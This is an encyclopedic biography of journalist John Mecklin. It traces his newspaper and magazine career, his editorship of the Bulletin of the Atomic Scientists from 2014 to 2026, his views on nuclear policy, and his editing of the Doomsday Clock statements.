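# John Mecklin, journalist and editor in chief of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists from 2014 to 2026

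## Reporter and magazine editor, 1978 to 2011

John Mecklin is an American journalist who edited the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists from January 2014 until he stepped down in 2026. Before that, he spent about thirty years as a newspaper reporter and then as the editor of city weeklies and small magazines. He shares his name with the journalist and diplomat John Mecklin (1918 to 1971).

Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the Bulletin, a nonprofit publisher, in 1945. It runs a free website and a subscription magazine, and the editor in chief is responsible for the journalism in both. The organization is best known for the Doomsday Clock, a yearly symbol that uses minutes or seconds to midnight to show how close the world is to a man-made global catastrophe. A panel of outside experts, the Science and Security Board, sets the Clock.

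### Texas, Phoenix, San Francisco

Mecklin started in 1978 as a reporter for the Williamson County Sun, a twice-weekly paper in rural Texas, according to *Changing of the Guard*, a notice introducing him to readers of High Country News, a later employer. He went on to the Houston Post, a big-city daily, and covered the 1991 Gulf War from Saudi Arabia and Iraq. His official Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists biography, *John Mecklin*, describes his job at the Post as investigative reporting. After Houston, he completed a master's degree in public administration at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government in 1993, and from then on he worked as an editor.

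His first post was at Phoenix New Times, a free alternative newsweekly funded by advertising and known for long investigative articles and cultural coverage. Its parent company, also called New Times, owned a chain of such papers and bought SF Weekly in San Francisco in 1995. Mecklin moved to SF Weekly as editor in 1997 and stayed until September 2005.

### "Fallout"

The best evidence of how Mecklin edited comes from "Fallout," a two-part series that SF Weekly published in 2001. Its reporter, Lisa Davis, had joined New Times in Phoenix in 1994, while he was editor there, so the two had probably worked together before. She described the project in 2002 in The IRE Journal, the magazine of Investigative Reporters and Editors.

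While writing a feature about the inventor of a deep-sea submersible, Davis came across a passing reference to fish that fed around barrels of nuclear waste near the Farallon Islands, off San Francisco. She traced the waste back to the Hunters Point Shipyard, a 500-acre former naval base that the city planned to take over for a redevelopment that included 1,800 units of housing. From 1946 to 1969, the base had housed the Naval Radiological Defense Laboratory. The Navy created the laboratory to study and clean ships from the atomic tests near Bikini, and it grew into the military's largest center for applied nuclear research.

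A branch of the National Archives in San Bruno, south of the city, held 650 cubic feet of the laboratory's records, many of them still classified. Their age helped Davis, because a federal record can usually be declassified on request once the period and the reason for keeping it secret have expired. She asked for about ten boxes at a time, waited for the archivists to clear what they could, and then spent a few days reading in a locked room. Some boxes held only a few sheets of paper. She worked out what had happened from officers' letters and old invoices, including one from United Airlines, which had billed the base in 1952 for delivering 67 pounds of synthetic radioisotopes. She also placed a note in the newsletters of an atomic veterans' association, and the calls she received led her to John Gessleman, a Navy gunner's mate in the 1950s. Gessleman had escorted barges of radioactive waste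 out under the Golden Gate Bridge. He and others had orders to shoot holes in the barrels so that they would sink.

Davis found that the laboratory had handled almost every known radioactive material, including at one point enough plutonium to kill 15 million people, in the middle of a city and apparently with little worry. Its scientists spread radioactive material on the ground to practice cleaning it up. They hung a radioactive source off the stern of a ship in the bay to see what would happen. The Navy oversaw the dumping of tons of radioactive sand and acid into the bay, burned radioactive fuel oil in a boiler and released the smoke, and sank an old aircraft carrier full of waste outside San Francisco. Davis could find no agency that monitored the undersea dump at the Farallones, which lies in a national marine sanctuary. Nobody had established how much waste was there or exactly where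 it was.

She did the reporting, and by her account Mecklin mostly made it possible. He decided that the project deserved her full time and took her off regular duties, though neither knew how long it would take. SF Weekly had seven full-time writers, and her colleagues carried the extra load. When W. Jackson Davis, a professor of environmental policy in Monterey who had studied the Farallon dump, suggested that graduate students might help, she took the idea to Mecklin, and the two worked out an internship agreement with the school's dean. Five students then built a database from her documents and, under the professor's supervision, analyzed the Navy's cleanup work in light of what she had learned about the materials used on the base. She and Mecklin also settled the structure together, with one part on the shipyard where the Navy made the waste and another on the sea floor where it dumped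 at least some of it.

Within weeks, San Francisco's members of Congress, led by Nancy Pelosi, asked the Secretary of the Navy to respond, and the city's Board of Supervisors wrote into law a voter-approved demand that the Navy clean the shipyard to the highest standards. Early in 2002 the city and the Navy agreed that San Francisco would not accept the first parcel of land until the Navy had fully described the dirtiest parts of the site. That March the Navy released a 634-page history of radiation at the shipyard. Its original environmental reports had covered the subject in about 20 pages. It's hard to say how much of this the series caused, since normal cleanup procedure called for such a history anyway and Davis reckoned the Navy was at least 15 years late with it.

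Mecklin went further in 2006, telling High Country News that the stories had stopped the development proposal "in its tracks." That looks like an overstatement. Davis herself described conditions and delays, and *This land is whose land?*, the Center for Health Journalism's later history of the shipyard, calls her series thorough but says the transfer of the land to the city still seemed inevitable after it. The subject remained worth investigating. Years later, reporters looking into the same laboratory for the San Francisco Public Press' *Exposed Part 1* found that its scientists had knowingly exposed at least 1,073 people to radiation between 1946 and 1963.

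He also said that "Fallout" won nearly every major journalism award short of a Pulitzer. The series did win many awards, but the most prestigious, the George Polk Award for environmental reporting, went to Davis alone, according to Long Island University's *Past George Polk Award Winners* and the Associated Press' *Sept. 11 terrorist attacks, Afghanistan dominate Polk awards for journalistic excellence* (2002). IRE named both Davis and Mecklin on its 2001 certificate for local weeklies, but the judges' citation, printed in the May/June 2002 issue of The IRE Journal, describes only her work: 13 months on a highly technical project, and thousands of pages of government documents, many of them declassified at her request. The Association of Alternative Newsweeklies (AAN), the papers' trade group, also named both on its first prize for investigative reporting at larger papers. AAN's *Alternative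 Newsweekly Award Winners Announced* (2002) also lists the John Bartlow Martin award among the series' honors.

### The fight with the Bay Guardian

SF Weekly had a local rival, the San Francisco Bay Guardian, an independent left-wing weekly that Bruce Brugmann edited and co-owned. According to The Stranger's *The Great Left Coast Newspaper War*, Brugmann and New Times co-owner Michael Lacey had hated each other for decades, and their hatred grew after Lacey arrived in 1995 to announce that New Times had bought SF Weekly.

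In October 2004 the Guardian sued the New Times chain and two of its papers, SF Weekly and the East Bay Express. It alleged that the chain repeatedly sold advertisements for less than they cost to produce and offered advertisers secret deals to keep them out of the Guardian. AAN's *Bay Guardian Sues New Times for Predatory Pricing* (2004) noted that both practices would break California law.

Mecklin replied in print the following week. He wrote that the Guardian was mounting a "smelly BS-offensive" with "very little truth" in it, and that the lawsuit was the "capper." He said SF Weekly had prospered over the years while the Guardian struggled. He wrote about the dispute at more length in February 2005, according to AAN's summaries of both pieces. He suggested that the Guardian's money troubles came largely from buying a new office building and might have prompted the suit. He also gave examples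 of the Guardian selling advertisements below cost.

If the examples were accurate, they were a fair point against the Guardian, but they did little to answer the charge, because the Guardian's own discounts don't show that the defendant's were innocent. Mecklin was also hardly neutral, since he was arguing his employer's side of an ongoing lawsuit in one of the papers being sued.

SF Weekly made much the same case at trial in early 2008. According to the San Francisco Press Club, everyone agreed that the Guardian had been through hard times, but SF Weekly blamed Brugmann for them. The defendants also argued that their pricing helped competition by keeping rates low for advertisers. The Guardian answered that a national chain could afford to lose money until its local competitor went out of business, and that SF Weekly wanted to become the "only game in town."

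The jury sided with the Guardian in March 2008. According to Santos's *Untying the Guardian Knot* (2010), it found that the chain had set out to destroy the Guardian after buying SF Weekly, and that SF Weekly had systematically sold display advertising below cost with intent to injure. The Guardian's case was easier to prove under California law than it would have been under federal law. *Competitive Hyperbole Leads to Treble Damages* (2010), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that California requires a company complaining of below-cost pricing to show only that the defendant priced below cost, meant to harm a competitor and did harm it. The federal Sherman Act also requires proof that the defendant could later recoup its losses, normally by raising prices once the competitor has gone. The award of a little over $6 million grew to about $16 million after the judge trebled the damages.

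An appeals court upheld the judgment in August 2010, and that November the California Supreme Court voted 6 to 1 not to hear the case. By then the sum had reached $21 million with interest, according to *Stop The Presses!* (2010), a summary by another law firm, Constantine Cannon. The two sides settled in 2011.

Mecklin had left in September 2005, and the verdict was about how the chain priced advertisements, not how he ran a newsroom. But he had told his readers there was little truth in the Guardian's campaign, and the jury and the appeal court disagreed with him on its central charge.

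### Key West and High Country News

After SF Weekly, he spent a few months as consulting executive editor for the launch of Key West, a regional magazine directed by the publication designer Roger Black. In November 2006, he became editor of High Country News, a Colorado-based biweekly that covers the American West, especially its land and environment. He promised gradual change. When he left about a year later, the magazine's farewell notice, *The Changing Editorial Guard*, credited him with an overdue overhaul of how copy moved through the office, cover stories of much broader scope, and a push into multimedia and the web.

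The magazine's writer Ray Ring won two national prizes around this time, but only one was for work published under Mecklin. Ring's 2006 Polk Award was for "Taking Liberties," which showed that a wealthy New York real estate investor was behind ballot measures to cripple land-use planning in six Western states. The article ran on July 24, 2006, under Mecklin's predecessor, Greg Hanscom, almost four months before Mecklin's appointment. Mecklin gave that date when he announced the prize in *We're Honored* (2007). Ring's 2008 Sidney Hillman award was for "Disposable Workers of the Oil and Gas Fields," a cover story published on April 2, 2007, during Mecklin's tenure (High Country News, *Hillman Award for Ray Ring*). The Bulletin's biography of Mecklin mentions a Polk and a Hillman among the prizes of writers "working at his direction," which is correct if the Polk is the one Davis won.

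### Miller-McCune

In the fall of 2007 Mecklin moved to Santa Barbara, California, to build a magazine almost from scratch. Sara Miller McCune, who had founded the academic publisher Sage with her husband in 1965, provided the money. She wanted the magazine to explain how significant research could be put to practical use in dealing with social problems. Sage was the main backer, and a nonprofit center published the magazine under the name Miller-McCune. The print edition came out every two months, and the website carried new articles daily.

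Mecklin's note in the first issue, in 2008, was blunter than the founder's statement, complaining of "fact-free spin, blowhard punditry and abject truthiness." He bet that a large audience wanted well-researched solutions without "happy-talk," as quoted in Noozhawk's *Local Philanthropist Launches National Magazine*. At his newsweeklies, staff reporters had done the investigating. The new magazine's first contributors included a Princeton researcher writing on Mexican immigration and trade, a former congressman on terrorism, and a tax lawyer on corporate loopholes, according to the Santa Barbara Independent.

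The magazine started with a circulation of 100,000. The Santa Barbara Independent's *McCune Recognized for Long Form Journalism* (2010) explained that this combined paid subscriptions with copies sent to people in high positions, such as chief executives and government officials. The article appeared when a trade magazine honored the founder for making long articles succeed. Mecklin cheerfully admitted that many readers had never asked for the magazine. He recalled letter after letter that began with some version of "I don't know how I got on the list" and went on to call it the best magazine the writer had ever read. By 2011 he counted tens of thousands of paying print subscribers, hundreds of thousands of monthly website visitors, and many honors, including an award from the Society of Environmental Journalists.

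He resigned on April 19, 2011, in a memo to the staff that Poynter (2011), the journalism school's news site, published in full six days later. He compared editors to houseguests and wrote that the best "make sure never to stay too long." He said he was leaving mainly because he had begun to feel "done." The last six months had been less fun than the previous 37, partly because of "creative differences," which he thought were "more symptoms than malady." The magazine had met so many of its first goals that he had caught himself thinking about what to do next, and he considered that a bad state of mind for a head editor who meant to stay. He planned to finish the July/August issue, leave on May 19, rest for some months and then take on something new.

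Mecklin didn't say what the differences were about, but they may have been related to the magazine's change of course soon afterward. UC Santa Cruz (2011) reported in a profile of Maria Streshinsky, a former student, that she left the Atlantic that May to replace him and lead a major relaunch. In February 2012, Miller-McCune became Pacific Standard, with a stronger West Coast identity and a more mainstream pitch. It is unclear whether Mecklin had argued against any of these changes.

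In October 2011 Mecklin wrote about alternative weeklies, the kind of paper where he had made his name. He argued that city dailies and weeklies had lost whole classes of advertising to the internet, and that online, where revenue was low, people in the business often thought a 5,000-word story "not just uneconomical, but ludicrous." He doubted that any alternative weekly would again pay for a 13-month investigation like the one behind "Fallout." He also worried about losing a training ground for writers, since Susan Orlean, David Carr and others had started at these papers. According to Romenesko (2011), he proposed that the owners find a partner to package, market and sell their long articles online, though he admitted that he was "not smart enough" to say exactly how.

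The hard part was finding someone to pay, as his own best example suggests. According to the San Francisco Bay Guardian's account of the lawsuit, SF Weekly lost money every year and relied on its parent company's resources to stay open. If that is right, advertising had not covered the cost of "Fallout" even before newspapers lost ads to the internet, and a partner selling articles online would have had to replace the parent company's subsidy as well as the lost ad revenue.

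## Running the Bulletin's magazine and website

Mecklin had known the Bulletin for about twenty years before he worked there. In the early 1990s, one of his writers, researching a story about the modernization of a tactical weapon, showed him several Bulletin articles on the subject. Mecklin thought they were very good and read the magazine on and off after that. When he later saw an opening at the Bulletin, he said, it looked like somewhere he could "feel good about working." He gave this account in September 2015 to London Bubble, a theatre company that was interviewing people about Hiroshima, and the transcript appears in its *After Hiroshima Research interview* (2018).

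Mecklin joined the Bulletin as deputy editor in 2011, the year he left Miller-McCune. Nearly all the Bulletin's journalists had left for other jobs at almost the same time in 2010, and the new editor, Mindy Kay Bricker, started as the only member of the editorial staff, as she recalled in *Farewell, but not goodbye* (2013). When the Fukushima nuclear accident happened in March 2011, she had one or two part-time helpers at most. To fill a special issue, the executive director, Kennette Benedict, and the office coordinator wrote articles, and nearly half of the board members contributed too. In *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin*, a conversation with Benedict that he published in 2025, Mecklin remembered finding a "thin operation" with "everybody doing about 12 jobs at once."

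As deputy, Mecklin was responsible for coverage of biological and chemical weapons and emerging threats, including those from the life sciences. He also conceived and edited "Nuclear Exit," a three-issue series about the choices Germany, France and the United States faced over commercial nuclear power after Fukushima. In the same years he wrote regularly for the Columbia Journalism Review, according to the Bulletin's *John Mecklin to succeed Mindy Kay Bricker as Editor of the Bulletin* (2013). Benedict made him editor when Bricker left for Foreign Policy, and he took over on January 1, 2014. By then the editorial team had grown to five.

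### The editor and the boards

Benedict had designed much of the organization Mecklin worked in. She came to the Bulletin in 2005 from the MacArthur Foundation, one of its funders, and in 2008 she split its board in two. The Governing Board oversees finances and communications, while the Science and Security Board sets the Doomsday Clock and advises on what the Bulletin publishes. A chief executive, called the executive director when Mecklin started, runs the organization. Mecklin worked under Benedict, then Rachel Bronson, who arrived in February 2015, and then Alexandra Bell, a nuclear affairs expert appointed in early 2025.

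The editor in chief is the Bulletin's "final editorial authority," according to *Editor-in-Chief*, the notice that advertised Mecklin's job in 2026. The editor manages all the editorial staff, consults board members on existential risk and reports to the chief executive. The editor also helps draw up the annual editorial budget and supports fundraising. The notice describes the post as it stood when Mecklin left, but the division of labor between editor and advisers seems to be older. Bricker also wrote that members of the Science and Security Board had served as her editorial board, giving advice when she needed it.

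Mecklin had one staff for the website and the magazine. The magazine comes out six times a year and is also available in digital form. A subscription costs $7.99 a month and includes an archive going back to 1945. About 7,500 libraries carry the magazine.

### Editing scientists

As at Miller-McCune, experts wrote many of the Bulletin's articles, and the editors' main task was to make them readable.

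Mecklin approached experts for articles, and experts also offered to write about what they knew. He said he could email or telephone almost any major scientist in the world and get an answer, which he called "unimaginable for most journalists." An editor with a background in journalism then worked on the draft with the author. Mecklin told London Bubble that the aim was an article that a reasonably intelligent person with no special training would understand and want to read. He wanted the Bulletin to be as interesting as the New Yorker or the Economist, but with authors who knew their subjects better than most journalists could. Some authors must have found the editing difficult, because Bricker thanked them in a farewell for their patience with a "stringent editing process."

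Mecklin's favorite example in 2015 was an article with little new in it, a slightly changed rerun of a Bulletin piece on what one ordinary Russian warhead would do if it exploded over the middle of New York. By his summary, nothing would remain alive within seven miles, and people in basement shelters two or three levels down would cook. The article became one of the most-read the Bulletin had published in recent years, and many of the people who responded had not known that a single weapon could do this. Specialists had known it for decades, so an editor who considered only what was new to them would probably have turned the article down.

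A weakness of this approach is that experts writing about their own fields are unlikely to produce many investigations like "Fallout", which took an outsider to piece together. The Bulletin seems to have recognized the gap, since the 2026 notice asks the next editor to expand its investigative reporting. By then Mecklin had started some himself, with outside money for a project on artificial intelligence.

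Mecklin gave priority to existential dangers when choosing subjects. Benedict had already narrowed the range because she thought the Bulletin she took over was "all over the map," with articles on human rights and regional conflicts. In Salon's *Risk of nuclear catastrophe is worse than ever. We can change that* (2026), an interview about his retirement, Mecklin said that besides nuclear weapons and climate change, the Bulletin covers any technology that could threaten civilization, even if some people would survive. He put nuclear war ahead of climate change. In 2015 he noted that climate had more of the public's attention, but he thought the nuclear threat was "much more direct and immediate" because a war would happen quickly.

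The articles from his last months fit that order fairly well. Between April 16 and May 7, 2026, posts on the Bluesky account of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) linked to 17 articles, not counting one by Mecklin about his own job. Nine dealt with nuclear matters, three with climate, and five with biology or other technologies. The nuclear share may have been higher than usual because talks on Iran and a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were in the news. The existential test was fairly loose in practice, since the Bulletin ran articles on the cost of measles outbreaks and thin snow in the American West, which are unlikely to end civilization themselves but belong to subjects that might.

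### How much the audience grew, and why

In December 2025 Mecklin said that the website had roughly 600,000 readers a month, "15 or 20 times what it was when I got there," which implies a starting point of 30,000 to 40,000. He told Salon the following June that he was counting from 2014, when he became editor. About half of the readers lived outside the United States. About half were under 35, and 70 percent were under 45.

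The 2026 job notice gives a lower figure of more than 500,000 readers a month. From the same starting point, 500,000 would be growth of about 12 to 17 times. The two numbers are compatible, and the site's monthly traffic varies anyway. Mecklin recalled that the Clock announcement of January 2015 brought in hundreds of thousands of visits. It's safe to say that the audience grew enormously, but the exact factor is uncertain because both figures come from the Bulletin and the starting level is based on Mecklin's rough multiple.

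It is hard to say who deserves the credit for the Bulletin's young, international readership, but Mecklin said it was "mostly because of" Benedict's decision to drop print and "go digital," which she made before he arrived. The chair of her board, a former publisher of the Harvard Business Review, had told her that the Bulletin should get out of "the manufacturing and shipping business." Going digital saved money and let readers in other countries see each issue at the same time as Americans. But it also led the print-minded editors to leave one by one, and some older readers warned Benedict that she would lose them. Google scanned every back issue from 1945 on, and Sage, the publisher behind Miller-McCune, helped put the magazine in libraries around the world.

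Mecklin was probably right about who the readers were, but the decision can't explain most of the growth in readership, which must have come from something that happened after 2014. The Bulletin was already digital by then, so the 30,000 to 40,000 readers he started with were website readers too.

Mecklin's work depended partly on fundraising. Soon after Benedict arrived, she didn't know how she would make the next month's payroll. A former colleague told her to ask ten friends for $3,000 each, and pledged the first $3,000 himself. She raised about $30,000 in a week. Grants followed from MacArthur, the Carnegie Corporation and others, and the University of Chicago provided free offices. Without that help the Bulletin might have closed before Mecklin could edit it, and without steady fundraising later he could not have hired people. He had no multimedia editors when he came and two by 2025.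 One of them, Erik English, suggested making videos of the Nuclear Notebook, a dry column of facts about the world's arsenals that the Bulletin has published since the 1980s. Mecklin contributed by having a good person on staff and letting him try the idea. Each video now gets 80,000 to 100,000 views.

Bronson's part is the hardest to separate from Mecklin's, because she was chief executive for about ten of his twelve years as editor. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) announced that she would direct its publishing programs, events and public communications, including the Clock announcements that brought many people to the site. Benedict praised her for outreach programs and for bringing artists into conversation with scientists. Mecklin wrote that her work was evident in "almost every successful aspect of the organization." He had a reason to be gracious in an anniversary issue,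 but her duties and the dates of her tenure support his claim.

World events also helped. In 2015 Mecklin thought that Russia's actions in Ukraine and the negotiations with Iran had brought nuclear weapons back into the news, and that this was helping the Bulletin's readership and its citations in major newspapers. He and Bronson seem to have built the audience together, on a site that Benedict and Bricker had saved, in a decade that gave people more reasons to worry. Mecklin's own contribution was the articles, which were probably the main reason that readers who came for the Clock returned.

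### His own views on nuclear weapons

Mecklin also argued about nuclear policy under his own name. He wrote about an issue of Foreign Affairs whose lead article claimed that nuclear weapons mattered little, and compared reading the replies to watching Russian car crash videos. He admitted that readers might expect someone in his job to think the weapons mattered.

One of his main arguments was that the world can't rely on deterrence, the idea that nobody will start a nuclear war because the other side would destroy them in return. He told London Bubble that crediting deterrence for seventy years without a major war was "not a trivial argument," and that leaders who had seen the briefings knew a nuclear war would be suicidal. But he thought luck had also played a part and could run out. Deterrence works on leaders who are deciding whether to attack, but it does much less about a false alarm,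 when they think an attack is already on its way. He had not changed his mind by 2026, when he told Salon that the most likely route to war was a faulty warning followed by "a response to the response," or the limited use of one or two small weapons, which most war games show escalating to full nuclear war.

His most vivid example was a Norwegian rocket launch in the 1990s that looked to Russian analysts like the start of an American attack. In his telling, President Boris Yeltsin's military advisers almost unanimously urged him to launch, and he refused. "A drunk saved the world once," Mecklin said, and he did not want to gamble on it happening again. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, not the weather satellite he remembered, and it's doubtful that Yeltsin's advisers were that close to agreement. But his argument doesn't depend on those details, because the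 false alarm did happen.

Mecklin favored modest measures: smaller arsenals, lower alert levels, agreements to notify other countries, and a promise to keep to treaty limits after the treaties had expired. He pointed out that in 1991 and 1992 American and Russian leaders had taken thousands of weapons out of service without long treaty negotiations. He did not go as far as calling for abolition. If the United States, Russia and China each came down to 200 warheads, he asked, how would any of them dare go to zero while other countries still had 20 or 30? He found that question "almost theological" and preferred to work on cuts that every country could safely make. The strength of his position is that a believer in deterrence could accept nearly all of it.

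His other argument was that such decisions were too often driven by the question "Who makes money?" In 2015 he complained that the United States was planning to replace its missiles, bombers and submarines at a cost of $350 billion over ten years, and that hardly any voters knew. In 2026 his chief example was the plan to build new plutonium pits, the cores that trigger nuclear weapons. He said the government was spending billions on them even though the country already had thousands in storage and studies showed that these did not degrade in a dangerous way. He blamed members of Congress from South Carolina and New Mexico, where the work would take place, and colleagues who didn't care enough to stop them. His point about degradation is a good answer to anyone who says the old pits are wearing out, but a weaker one to someone who wants warheads of a new design, since the condition of the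 old pits doesn't settle that question.

He also sharply criticized his own side. He told Salon that many news organizations avoided the subject because it was frightening and drew fewer clicks than cat videos, and that the nuclear movement needed "better activists." He said the few members of Congress who cared introduced a bill once a year that had no chance of passing.

The Salon interview was much more political than the Bulletin's official voice. In its mission statement, the Bulletin promises that it is not partisan and has "one prejudice: We are opposed to extinction." Mecklin agreed that Iran should not get a nuclear weapon, but called the way the Trump and Netanyahu governments had tried to prevent it "as dumb as it gets." He said that Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin were not the leaders the world needed. He had been more careful in 2015, when he called himself "just the editor"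 and responded to the charge that the Bulletin was a bunch of peaceniks by saying that many of its board members supported nuclear power. Although he criticized Moscow and Beijing as well as Washington, anyone who wanted to call the Bulletin left-leaning could have quoted him.

### Departure

On May 4, 2026, the Bulletin announced that Mecklin was stepping down after 12 years as editor in chief. The announcement linked to his article "Take my job, please," which gave reasons a good journalist should want to replace him. He had compared editors to houseguests when he left Miller-McCune, but he stayed at the Bulletin longer than at any of his earlier magazines. The advertised salary for his successor was $140,000 to $160,000 a year, and applications were due by June 5.

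In June, Mecklin expected to leave in "a couple months." He was still signing notices on August 5, when *Apply to be a 2026 Bulletin Editorial Fellow* (Mecklin, 2026) sought one group of fellows in biosecurity and another in disruptive technology and AI. That month the Bulletin named Sharon Weinberger its new editor in chief, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *I'm an optimist at heart* (2026), so the handover probably took place in August or soon after.

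Weinberger had been national security editor of the Wall Street Journal since 2022, and her books include a history of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and a travel book about nuclear weapons sites, according to Hachette's *Sharon Weinberger*. Her latest, *Valley of Death*, is about Silicon Valley's new military contractors. She has spent her whole career on national security, science and technology, whereas Mecklin came to the Bulletin as a general magazine editor who had worked on one big nuclear investigation.

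Mecklin is now a fellow of the Extraordinary Think And Do Tank (TANDO), a nonprofit. Its page about him describes him as a journalist, novelist and editor who specializes in narrative journalism.

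## His part in the Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin's editor used to decide the time on the Clock. Eugene Rabinowitch, the founding editor, consulted colleagues but was responsible for every movement of the hand until he died in 1973, according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. The board of directors then took over, followed by the Science and Security Board, so Mecklin did not have the power to set the Clock as editor in chief.

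### From the board's meetings to the interviews

CNN (2018) reported that the board met twice a year, in June and November, to discuss world events and moved the hand in January if it saw a need. Bronson, then chief executive, said the members asked whether humanity was safer or in more danger than a year earlier, and how the danger compared with that of the previous seventy-odd years. They also consulted the Board of Sponsors, an advisory group that included 15 Nobel laureates in 2018 and eight in 2026.

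In an email interview for the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), Mecklin called these discussions extensive and said they covered the ways one threat can worsen another, such as automation in the command of nuclear weapons. He didn't claim any part in the decision. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board*, a list of members from Bronson's time, includes her alongside physicists, climate scientists, a retired Air Force general and Jerry Brown, the former governor of California, but not Mecklin. He told Salon about "my science and security board," but its members did not work for him. He may have influenced them informally, but there is no sign that he had a vote.

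Mecklin's formal role included editing the written statement that explains the Clock decision. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) has the line "Editor, John Mecklin" directly under the board's name. The statements for 2017, 2019, 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2025 have the same credit. The web version of the 2016 statement, *It is still three minutes to midnight* (2016), has only the board's byline.

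Common Dreams (2022), a news site, described that year's statement as "authored by" Mecklin. "Editor" is the safer word, because the board's members write as "we" and take responsibility for the contents, but it is unclear who wrote the first drafts. At least some of the language came from the board. It began calling the state of the world a "new abnormal" while preparing for its Clock discussions in the fall of 2018, and the phrase went into the next statement. Mecklin may have written the 2022 line "The doorstep of doom is no place to loiter," which sounds more like a magazine editor than a committee of scientists, but this is only a guess.

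The chief executive oversees the Clock's management and usually leads the announcement, though board members sometimes do the unveiling. The Bulletin held its first press conference in 1998, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. Benedict made the announcement a much bigger event in 2007, with a transatlantic presentation involving Stephen Hawking that CNN broadcast live. Bronson read out the time in January 2020, and Bell moved the hand in 2026. Mecklin and the board member Lynn Eden helped present the Clock at Stanford University in January 2016.

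Speaking to the press is one of the board's listed duties, and Mecklin also gave interviews after the Clock announcements. In 2021 he said the pandemic had shown how unprepared and unwilling countries were to handle global emergencies (Dacey, 2021, *Doomsday Clock remains perilously close to midnight*). He told Benedict that when he said where he worked, people at parties looked blank until he mentioned the Clock. In 2015 he told London Bubble he was surprised by how many people wanted to borrow it for their own purposes. The Bulletin allowed only uses that suited its aims.

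### The times, 2014 to 2026

The Clock stood at five minutes to midnight when Mecklin became editor. It had been there since 2012, according to *Bulletin of Atomic Scientists Moves 'Doomsday Clock' Ahead Two Ticks* (Jacobson and Bradley, 2015). The board moved the Clock seven times while he was editor.

| January | Seconds to midnight | The board's main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 180 | Leaders had failed to act on climate change, nuclear modernization and oversized arsenals |
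| 2017 | 150 | Reckless approaches to nuclear weapons and a growing disregard for expertise, above all on climate |
| 2018 | 120 | Leaders had not responded effectively to the threats of nuclear war and climate change |
| 2020 | 100 | Online information warfare was making both threats harder to deal with, and leaders were rejecting negotiations and institutions |
| 2023 | 90 | The war in Ukraine |
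| 2025 | 89 | The world was perilously close to disaster, and any delay in changing course made catastrophe more likely |
| 2026 | 85 | A failure of leadership, as major powers became more aggressive and nationalistic |

All seven changes to the clock during Mecklin's editorship were toward midnight, so he never edited a statement announcing that the world had become safer. The clock has changed 27 times since 1947, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*. Eight of those changes moved the hand away from midnight, most recently in 2010.

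Mecklin was editor in 2015, when six world powers reached a nuclear agreement with Iran and nearly 200 countries adopted the Paris climate accord. In January 2016 the board praised both agreements but kept the hand at three minutes to midnight, because relations between the United States and Russia had worsened and the pledges made in Paris were too small. It assessed nuclear weapons and climate change separately, and wrote that the mixed record on climate gave no reason to move the hand either way.

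The 2017 change was the most political. The Bulletin announced in its press release, *It is now two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017), that the board had for the first time acted partly on the words of one person, Donald Trump, who had been president for less than a week.

### The January 2026 statement

The last Clock statement Mecklin edited opens with the decision and the reason for it. The board wrote that it had warned of disaster a year earlier, and that Russia, China, the United States and other countries had since become more hostile to one another. The statement then discusses each danger in turn and ends with proposals. Longer companion pages on each danger, such as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026), also credit Mecklin as editor.

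On nuclear weapons, the board cited three conflicts in 2025 that involved nuclear powers and could have escalated: the war in Ukraine, the fighting between India and Pakistan in May, and the Israeli and American attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June. It described a full-blown arms race, with China adding warheads and the United States planning Golden Dome, a missile defense system that would put interceptors in space. New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, was about to expire.

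In the climate section, the board reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had reached 150 percent of its preindustrial level, that 2024 was the warmest year in a 175-year record, and that Europe had suffered more than 60,000 heat-related deaths for the third time in four years. It was harshest on the American government, which it accused of having "essentially declared war on renewable energy."

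The least familiar danger in the statement is mirror life. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and a laboratory might one day build bacteria from their mirror images. Such a cell could evade the normal controls on growth and spread through every ecosystem, killing people, animals and plants. Scientists from nine countries had warned against making one in December 2024. The board also worried about biological weapons, the decline of American public health agencies, and artificial intelligence.

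Its final subject was the rise of nationalistic autocracy. The board argued that this makes the other threats harder to reverse because it discourages cooperation and makes leaders less accountable, but did not consider it an existential threat in itself.

The proposals are fairly modest, and none requires a country to disarm. The United States and Russia can resume talks on limiting their arsenals, and all nuclear states can avoid destabilizing missile defenses and keep to the moratorium on explosive tests. Countries can agree to prevent the creation of mirror life and to make it harder to use artificial intelligence to design biological threats. Congress can restore incentives for renewable energy. The United States, Russia and China can discuss guidelines for artificial intelligence in their armed forces, especially in nuclear command. The nuclear proposals are close to those Mecklin made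 under his own name.

The board gave many reasons to worry but did not explain why it chose 85 seconds rather than 80 or 88.

### Critics, and Mecklin's answer

Some call the Clock arbitrary because of how it was first set. Martyl Langsdorf, the artist who drew it for a 1947 cover, put the hand at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye." The Christian Science Monitor's *Why the 'Doomsday Clock' says, we're still 3 minutes from midnight* raised this point and questioned whether experts in physics and the environment were qualified to judge world politics.

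The doubt about expertise is the weaker objection, at least for the later board, whose members included Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, and Jon Wolfsthal, a former senior official at the National Security Council. An arbitrary starting point doesn't prevent the Clock from showing change either, just as people can use the Fahrenheit scale to tell whether it is getting colder even though its zero is arbitrary.

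Unlike a thermometer, the Clock has no fixed scale. Rabinowitch left the hand at seven minutes to midnight from 1960 until 1963, when he moved it back to twelve after the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Taken literally, the Clock put the world about five times farther from catastrophe during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 than in January 2026. A defender can reasonably reply that the hand is meant to follow long trends, and that a 13-day crisis was over before a magazine could react. But this makes comparisons between decades very unreliable, and the board has made them. In 2020 it called the security situation more dangerous than at any time in the Cold War.

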